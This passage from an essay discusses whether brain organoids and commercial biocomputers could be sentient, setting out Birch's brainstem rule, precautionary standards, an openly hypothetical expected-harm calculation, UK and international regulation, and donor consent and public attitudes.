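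Brain cell numbers also vary in ways that nobody treats as morally important. *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling* (Barrett and Godfrey, 2026) reports that females of a solitary desert bee have 1.44 million brain cells of all kinds on average, and males 0.89 million. It would be strange to conclude that a female matters 60% more. One species of tiny wasp has only 215 brain neurons with a nucleus, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, though such miniature insects still fly, mate and search for hosts. A minimum count high enough to exclude today's cultures could exclude many animals too.

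### Brainstem-like circuits

Birch proposes a trigger based on what the tissue does. He first defines a "sentience candidate" as a system for which the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore when making policy, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions.

Birch decides which possibilities are realistic by listing five positions on what sentience requires. The most restrictive limits it to brain mechanisms found only in primates. The most generous requires only midbrain circuits, or structures that do similar work in other animals, such as insects. Birch thinks scientists can agree to take all five seriously while disagreeing about which is correct. He leaves out the full version of integrated information theory, which he considers speculative and without empirical support. The theory's defenders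 would hardly accept its exclusion, so the agreement he describes is not complete.

All five positions imply that a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working cannot feel, whether the brainstem produces feeling or only switches on the cortex. Birch bases his "brainstem rule" on this agreement. Under the rule, an organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it grows or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and leads to sleep-wake cycles. An artificial substitute for the brainstem would count too.

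The rule marks one point at which researchers could no longer be confident that feeling was absent. It does not imply that an organoid meeting it would be sentient, or that an organoid without a brainstem could never be a candidate. One objection is that Birch bases the rule on whole people, and an organoid has no body. He replies that scientists have no right to assume that a working brainstem would stop supporting feeling if the rest of the body were removed. An organoid with a brainstem would be a similar system, made by growing brain tissue instead of removing a body.

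Present CL1 cultures do not meet the rule, but it might be hard to apply to a future biocomputer. Software could create a daily cycle of activity by stimulating a culture by day and leaving it quiet at night, though a timer does much less than a brainstem, which adjusts the brain's state to the body's needs. People would have to decide how much of the brainstem's work an artificial substitute must do for a culture to meet the rule.

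### Loops and signs of valence

Sensory and motor connections are another possible trigger. Birch describes an organoid that grew the beginnings of eyes on its own. In another experiment, researchers grew organoids for a year and placed them next to a piece of mouse spinal cord with muscle attached. The organoids connected to the spinal cord and made the muscle contract. Such connections weaken the objection that an organoid is cut off from the world.

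Closed loops do not make an organoid's behaviour easy to interpret. Kreitmair compares an organoid connected to muscle to an alien whose movements might match its experiences perfectly but which nobody on Earth could interpret. A muscle twitch would not reveal whether the organoid was in pain, and a lack of movement might only show that it could not control the muscle. Closed loops are also common in biocomputers and household thermostats. They are a reason to examine a system more closely, but are not enough on their own to trigger precautions.

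Signs of valence would be much more relevant to sentience. In animals, researchers look for behaviour such as tending a wound, accepting some harm to get a reward, or seeking a painkiller when injured. *Neural Organoids* (2026), a paper on how to handle the possibility of sentience, notes that present cortical organoids lack the behaviour needed for such comparisons. They also lack nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage.

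The lack of nociceptors is reassuring but not decisive. People can feel pain in a limb they have lost, and Birch warns that an organoid with pain circuits might activate them without any injury. Behaviour, in turn, could wrongly suggest pain. If engineers trained a culture to release a painkiller whenever it received a certain signal, the release would show only that the culture had learned to respond to the signal. The most worrying finding would be a combination, such as working circuits of the kind that produce unpleasant feelings in animals, together with untrained responses that change when researchers add a painkiller.

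### How much evidence should trigger a rule

In *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, Birch and Browning start from a familiar idea in animal welfare, that uncertainty about an animal's sentience should not delay proportionate protection. Birch later argues that it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that could cause a sentience candidate to suffer without considering proportionate precautions. People may disagree about which precautions are proportionate, but they should not put off the decision indefinitely.

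His two main responses are to ban the creation of a particular type of organoid, either for a set time or indefinitely, or to allow research on it only after an ethical review that weighs the possible harm against the benefits, as reviewers do for animal experiments. He rejects a ban on all organoid research because organoids could replace many experiments on animals that clearly suffer. It would be inconsistent to protect organoids that might feel something by experimenting on more mice, which certainly do.

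*Neural Organoids* calls for stronger evidence, arguing that restrictions are justified only when there is a "non-trivial empirical likelihood" that a type of organoid can have experiences with valence. Much of the dispute depends on what "possible" means. It is possible that organoids can feel in the sense that nobody has ruled it out, but that does not make it at all likely. Present organoids do not meet the paper's standard, and it argues that they probably will not in the near or medium term.

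Both approaches imply that today's organoids do not need protection for their own sake. They could lead to different conclusions about an organoid with a working midbrain. Birch would call it a sentience candidate because at least one evidence-based theory implies that it could feel. A defender of the stricter rule could ask whether that theory has a non-trivial likelihood of being true. Neither standard sets a numerical threshold. Birch admits that his involves a value judgement, and the word "non-trivial" seems to require one too.

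Birch's rule is better for preparing in advance, because researchers can check for a brainstem and sleep cycles before anyone agrees on how likely it is that an organoid can feel. The stricter rule is better at preventing burdensome restrictions based on the mere possibility of feeling. A laboratory could combine the two by agreeing now on which findings would make it pause a project, and imposing no restrictions until one appeared.

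Some campaigners want to act earlier still. They warn of "brain farming", an industry that would sell the computing power of conscious living tissue or other new kinds of minds, and they suggest a worldwide pause in the wide sale of devices like the CL1. They need not believe that a CL1 has moral status. Their argument is about timing:

1. Future biocomputers might be able to suffer.
2. Once an industry has customers and investors, it is hard to restrict. Factory farming continues although most people accept that animals can suffer.
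3. Competition would put pressure on companies that tried to treat their cultures well.
4. So governments should restrict the trade while it is small.

The second step is plausible, but an immediate ban would stop the sale of devices that probably harm nobody. It could also harm animals. Cortical Labs advertises the CL1 for "animal-free testing", and some laboratories that could not buy one might go back to using mice. Exempting medical research would help, but then the rule would depend on the buyer's purpose rather than on what the cells can feel. A condition on sales would address the worry about timing with fewer drawbacks. Companies could sell present devices only if they agreed in advance to stop selling any later model that showed specified warning signs.

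### Whether this is a distraction

*Integrating neural organoids and AI* (Harris, McGivern and colleagues, 2026) argues that highly speculative talk about consciousness and moral status often overshadows the more immediate problems of combining organoids with AI. Researchers may use AI models to plan experiments on organoids, interpret the results or control how an organoid is stimulated, and the findings may eventually influence how doctors treat patients. If an AI model misreads an organoid's response to a drug, for example, a doctor could give the wrong drug to a patient, who can certainly suffer.

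The objection is a good reason to spend more effort on these problems than on the feelings of a CL1. Talk of sentient dishes also attracts more publicity than a badly tested medical model. But the two concerns do not always compete. Good records of how an AI system stimulates an organoid would help investigators explain a medical error, and would also show what had happened to the tissue if it later turned out to be able to feel. Agreeing on warning signs in advance takes little time, and by the time the question is no longer speculative, companies could already have made many of the devices.

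### A calculation with invented numbers

Production is already growing. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) reported that Cortical Labs was working on two small data centres. Particle.news reports about 120 CL1 units in Melbourne and plans for as many as 1,000 in Singapore.

To see why scale might matter, suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that cortical tissue can feel without a brainstem or a body. If it can, suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a culture as simple as a CL1's does. Both numbers are made up, and no experiment supports them. Together they give a probability p = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that each device spends h = 1,000 hours a year giving feedback that would feel bad to a culture that could feel. For N devices, the expected amount of bad feeling is:

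E = p × N × h

"Expected" means averaged over the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. The last column below shows the cost of a $1 million study of whether the cultures can feel, divided by the expected hours of bad feeling in a year.

| Devices | Expected hours of bad feeling a year | Cost of the study per expected hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | $500,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | $10,000 |
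| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | $10 |

The study looks like a poor use of money with 20 devices but cheap with a million, although each culture is no more likely to feel. Mass production makes less difference to precautions with a per-device cost. If gentler feedback cost $10 per device a year and removed all the bad feeling, it would cost $100 per expected hour of bad feeling prevented, whether there were 20 devices or a million. So the case for research and for rules set in advance gets stronger as production grows, while the case for changing each device depends mainly on p and h.

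The average of 100,000 hours does not show how the risk is distributed. If one CL1 culture can feel, similar ones probably can too. If a million devices are all alike in this respect, there is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of no bad feeling and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion hours of it. People can reasonably disagree about how much to give up to avoid a very unlikely disaster, and the formula does not resolve that disagreement.

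The value of p is a bigger problem. If the first guess were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, every expected amount would be a thousand times smaller, and no present evidence could show which guess was better. Birch says uncertainty about sentience is too severe for precise, agreed probabilities, and he would ask ethics reviewers to weigh the risks in broad terms instead. The calculation also assumes that the feedback would feel bad, but if the cultures could feel, the same pulses might be pleasant or neutral.

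Large numbers can also make almost any possibility seem urgent. A human body contains roughly 40 trillion bacteria. Someone who gave each a one in a trillion chance of being sentient would expect 40 sentient bacteria in every person, and would have to worry that a course of antibiotics might kill them. To avoid this, people need to decide which possibilities have enough evidence to include in the calculation. They can use Birch's idea of a sentience candidate to do so. It would exclude bacteria regardless of their number, and it gives no clear reason to include the cultures in today's CL1s. It would include even a single culture with a working brainstem.

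## How rules and public opinion draw the line

A neural culture with a working brainstem would be a sentience candidate under Birch's rule, but British law would treat it the same as the culture in a CL1. Current laws classify living material mainly by its source and kind, not by whether it might be sentient.

### How the law classifies a neuron culture

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, sets out the legal position in the United Kingdom in *Neural Organoids*. Neurons like those in a CL1 start as an adult's blood or skin, and their classification changes on the way to the chip:

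1. The blood or skin is human tissue. Under the Human Tissue Act 2004, which applies outside Scotland, a living donor has to consent before anyone stores it for medical research.
2. Technicians turn some of the cells into a line of stem cells, which can multiply for years. The Act excludes material created outside the body, so it does not cover the line.
3. Neurons grown from the line are outside the Act too. A company may be able to patent them, and no statute controls how it uses them.

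In practice the culture is a product that its owner can sell or throw away. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 doesn't cover it, because that Act protects only living vertebrates other than humans, and cephalopods such as octopuses. Even when the stem cells come from an embryo, the law on embryos stops applying once scientists have taken the embryo apart and made a cell line. Parliament never decided that such cultures don't matter. When it passed the Human Tissue Act 2004, after scandals over organs kept without proper consent, nobody had reason to expect laboratories to grow brain tissue.

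A comparison with three other things that British scientists study shows the effect.

| | Permission required by law | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Licences for the laboratory, the researcher and the project, after an ethical review | Scientists must replace animals where they can, use fewer and reduce their suffering |
| Octopus | The same | The same |
| Human embryo | A licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority | No growth in the laboratory beyond 14 days |
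| Neural organoid | None, though funders and universities may require a review | None on age, size or complexity |

*Ethical Challenges and Governance Strategies for Microphysiological Systems Technology* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses the 14-day rule as the typical limit in countries that allow embryo research. An embryo has no neurons at 14 days, so the rule cannot be meant to spare it pain. It makes more sense as protection for something that could become a person. An organoid has almost no potential to become a person, and British law would let a laboratory keep one indefinitely. The oldest organoids in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard were seven years old in November 2025 (Zimmer, 2025, New York Times).

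The protection of octopuses has more to do with their capacity to feel. A review of the evidence led Parliament to recognise cephalopods and decapods, such as crabs, as sentient in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. But scientists still do not need a licence under the 1986 Act to experiment on crabs or bees. The law can lag behind the evidence even where sentience is the reason for protecting animals.

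Putting an organoid into a mouse's brain would bring the experiment under the 1986 Act, but only to protect the mouse. Growing organoids can also use up mice, because one gel that laboratories use comes from mouse tumours. *Neural Organoids* reports that a single mouse supplies enough gel for 64 to 192 organoids. In Britain, the law would protect that mouse but not the organoids grown with its gel.

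The source of the cells matters even more in Germany. Scientists there may use embryonic stem cells only from imported lines that date from before 1 May 2007, and each project needs approval. These restrictions do not apply to reprogrammed adult cells, so two organoids with similar structure and activity could fall under different rules. In the United States, private money can fund work that federal money cannot, and federal law hardly regulates organoids made from reprogrammed cells.

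### What professional guidelines add

Where no law applies, laboratories mostly rely on the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). According to the guidelines, there is no evidence so far that organoids are conscious or perceive pain, but researchers should be aware of ethical issues that may arise as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories join several together. A laboratory growing organoids in a dish only has to report the work, however complex the tissue, according to the Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026).

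The guidelines do not specify what finding should turn a report into a full review. Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist who helped write the part on organoids, explains in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* that five years ago the group had a "let's wait and see attitude" because nobody knew how soon the technology would become a concern. He now thinks it has become one rather quickly. The society has substantially revised the guidelines only three times in 18 years.

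China published ethical guidelines specifically for organoids in April 2025. They call for specialised review committees and several methods of monitoring for signs of consciousness, including recording electrical activity. But the guidelines give no numerical thresholds, so a committee that found such a sign would have little help in deciding what to do.

The Nuffield Council concluded that it would be premature for Britain to go further and pass a law, because present organoids are models of brain tissue, not brains, and lack the complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience. It recommended instead that tissue banks, regulators, funders and journal editors write shared guidance, including a list of features that should trigger closer ethical review. Its starting list includes biological complexity comparable to a protected animal's, an attempt to reproduce responses to pain, and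 a connection to a computer that lets the tissue interact with an environment, which biocomputers have by design.

The Council is probably right about the law, since a statute written now would have to define a threshold that scientists cannot yet agree on. It says that Parliament should act if the evidence changes, but this plan has a weakness because nobody knows how much organoid research is going on in Britain or how complex the tissue has become. The Council therefore wants every research institution, including commercial ones, to keep a record of its projects. It would also like a national register, but admits that no existing body is an obvious host for it and that nobody could force laboratories to contribute without a new law.

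### The call for international oversight

On 6 November 2025 Arlotta, Sergiu Pașca of Stanford and 15 others published an article in *Science* calling for a "continuing international process to watch, and to guide" the field. They argued that a central body should follow the research because much of it crosses borders. They also asked for guidance specific to organoids and more effort to involve the public.

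Four days later, scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journalists met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had drawn up the first safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. According to the Asilomar Conference report, participants agreed that the field needs continuous monitoring, better communication with the public, and guidance that anticipates problems. They also suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that show evidence of sentience, and defining which combinations of size, complexity and function should require ethical review.

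They did not define those combinations. They also left open whether to create a new organisation or use an existing one, who would pay for it, and what would happen to a laboratory that ignored its advice. Hank Greely told Undark that most people seemed to want something "looking at this field" but that he saw no obvious consensus on what it should be or what "looking at" meant.

There is still a good argument for a permanent body. After 2015, several organisations studied the ethics of editing human embryos' genes, but one participant observed that few, if any, give the subject continuing attention. A one-off report on organoids could quickly go out of date. The 2021 edition of the ISSCR guidelines already does not fully cover assembloids.

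Patient advocates at the meeting did not want research to slow down, and the working groups generally preferred advice to binding rules, which is understandable in a field that may help people with severe brain disease. But people follow advice only if they have a reason to.

### Whether the rules reach companies

University scientists have several reasons to follow the ISSCR guidelines. Their institution may have a stem cell committee, their funder may require compliance, and a journal may refuse a paper that breaks the guidelines. A company that sells computing time needs neither a research grant nor a published paper. According to *Neural Organoids*, a growing share of organoid research takes place in the private sector, where there may be no established ethics review.

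Renting biocomputers over the internet widens the gap in oversight. FinalSpark charges around $1,000 a month for remote access to its organoids, and customers do not have to disclose how they intend to use them. A university committee could review an experiment that one of the university's scientists ran this way, but a private customer may have no such committee. The customer, the company and the cells can also be in three different countries.

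Cortical Labs and FinalSpark both work with bioethicists, according to JMIR, a publisher of medical research. They deserve credit for this, but they do it voluntarily, and a competitor could choose not to. The Asilomar participants also discussed biocomputing, and their report describes the ethical questions it raises as "largely theoretical". That is a fair description of the question of whether the tissue could matter morally, but not of the question of consent, since the CL1 had been on sale for eight months when the participants met.

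Hyun told Zimmer that if anything is going to support consciousness, it will be something like the large arrays of organoids that engineers want to build for computers. In the same article, Pașca calls it "ludicrous" to attribute intelligence to cells in a dish. They can both be right, because Pașca is talking about present cultures and Hyun about future ones. But if Hyun is right, the existing guidelines are weakest for commercial machines, where the risk may be greatest.

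### What donors agreed to

In July 2026, Nature's *Researchers are building computers that run on brain organoids* (2026) raised what it called a neglected ethical issue, that people who donate tissue for biomedical research might not know their cells are in biocomputers.

This can happen because most donors give broad consent, which covers a wide range of future research without naming each project. A stem cell line can then pass between laboratories for decades. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, scientists make a line to model the heart and later use it to grow neural organoids. The legal scholar Nita Farahany points out in The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* that organoids can also live for 1,000 days or more, which makes it hard to foresee every use.

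According to The Spectator, Cortical Labs makes its neurons from the blood of willing donors, including the company's founder. The magazine adds that some other firms buy human material from donors who probably do not know how it is used or that someone is making money from it.

Suppose a woman gives blood for research on Parkinson's disease because her father had it. Years later she learns that neurons with her DNA are playing a shooting game in a rented machine. Even if the neurons feel nothing and nobody has injured her, she could reasonably complain that people used her wish to help patients to get blood she would not have given for this purpose. The possible wrong is to her, and she is certainly a moral patient. She also has a privacy interest, because the cells carry her genome, and a leak could reveal facts about her health.

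A defender of broad consent can reply that the donor agreed to let others decide how her cells would be used, and that asking donors about every project would make research unworkable. Laboratories often don't keep the information they would need to trace donors, and some donors don't want to be contacted again. This is a good defence of using her cells to study a different disease, but a much weaker one for using them in a computer, because people who consent to unspecified medical research have been told that its purpose will be medical.

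Ethicists have proposed several alternatives:

- **Tiered consent** lets donors choose among types of use on the original form.
- **Dynamic consent** keeps in touch with donors, usually through a website or an app, and asks again when the research changes direction.
- **Consent for governance** asks donors to approve the rules and the committee that will decide on later uses.

Dynamic consent gives donors the most control, but it is expensive and depends on donors staying in touch. Guo and Zhang (2026) favour it in *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research*, a review of 86 articles. They also want ethics committees to reject vague consent forms and require forms to disclose any commercial potential. For computing, a tiered form would solve most of the problem at little cost, because biocomputers already exist and one extra question could cover them.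 The Nuffield Council similarly recommends that forms mention realistically foreseeable uses in organoids.

A new consent form does not help people who donated cells years ago. Once a laboratory has turned their cells into a cell line, they may not be able to withdraw in practice. Companies could avoid this problem by using only cell lines whose donors knew their cells might be used for computing. Cortical Labs' arrangement suggests that this is feasible.

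### What the public and donors think

Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues, in *Human brain organoids and stakeholders’ attitudes*, found 13 studies of what people think about brain organoids. Support was broad in all of them, but with conditions. These six show the range:

| Who took part | Number | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| US public | 2,095 in a survey, 35 in interviews | Most supported the research, and support did not depend on how conscious the organoids were supposed to be |
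| Public in the UK, US and elsewhere | 357 | Moral judgments depended on whether organoids might feel pain or see |
| Japanese public | 326 | 36% rejected broad consent for making brain organoids, and 37% said it depended on the circumstances |
| US donors and parents of child donors | 67 | They generally accepted broad consent for health research |
| Organoid researchers | 21 | They worried about consent and communication more than consciousness |
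| Dutch patients with neurological disorders | 19 | They generally accepted commercial involvement but feared excessive profit and loss of control |

The first two rows seem to conflict, but the studies used different questions. People may care about pain without caring much about consciousness described in general terms. The subject is also hard to explain. In the second study, the researchers excluded about a quarter of the participants for failing comprehension questions about the scenario.

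Consciousness does not appear to be people's main worry. Japanese respondents were more concerned about unanticipated risks, commercialisation and reproductive cloning, in that order. Some fears, such as that organoids could transfer thoughts, have little basis, and Inarimori and colleagues suggest addressing these with better information instead of new rules.

The Japanese and American findings on consent may be easier to reconcile. The American donors accepted broad consent for health research, whereas the Japanese respondents were asked specifically about brain organoids. Neither finding shows what donors would say about a commercial computer. A donor who accepts broad consent because it helps patients might refuse if the result were a games machine, but this is a guess, because none of the 13 studies is mainly about biocomputers.

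Other gaps are nearly as large. Seven of the 13 studies rely on interviews or group discussions with fewer than 70 people each, and nearly all the research comes from Europe, East Asia and the United States. *Neural Organoids* notes that nobody has carried out public engagement on the subject in Britain, although some British residents took part in the second study in the table. In a useful next study, researchers would tell several hundred tissue donors that companies can put neurons in computers, check that the donors understood, and ask whether they would agree to this use. The researchers could then vary whether the computer is described as testing medicines or playing games.

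Such a study would provide direct evidence about consent, which depends on what a person knows and wants, but no evidence about whether the neurons can feel. In one American study, some participants thought that a donor and an organoid grown from her cells remained connected in more than a physical way. A laboratory should take that belief seriously when it asks for her cells, but the belief does not make the organoid share her feelings.

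Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, told KIOS that the mere existence of the pain pathway in Pașca's assembloid is enough to make the public think the tissue is suffering. That belief does not determine whether the tissue suffers, and an indifferent public would not protect a later assembloid that could. Legal recognition does not determine it either. Parliament did not give octopuses the capacity to suffer by protecting them, and the law could still treat a future assembloid as a product even if it had that capacity.
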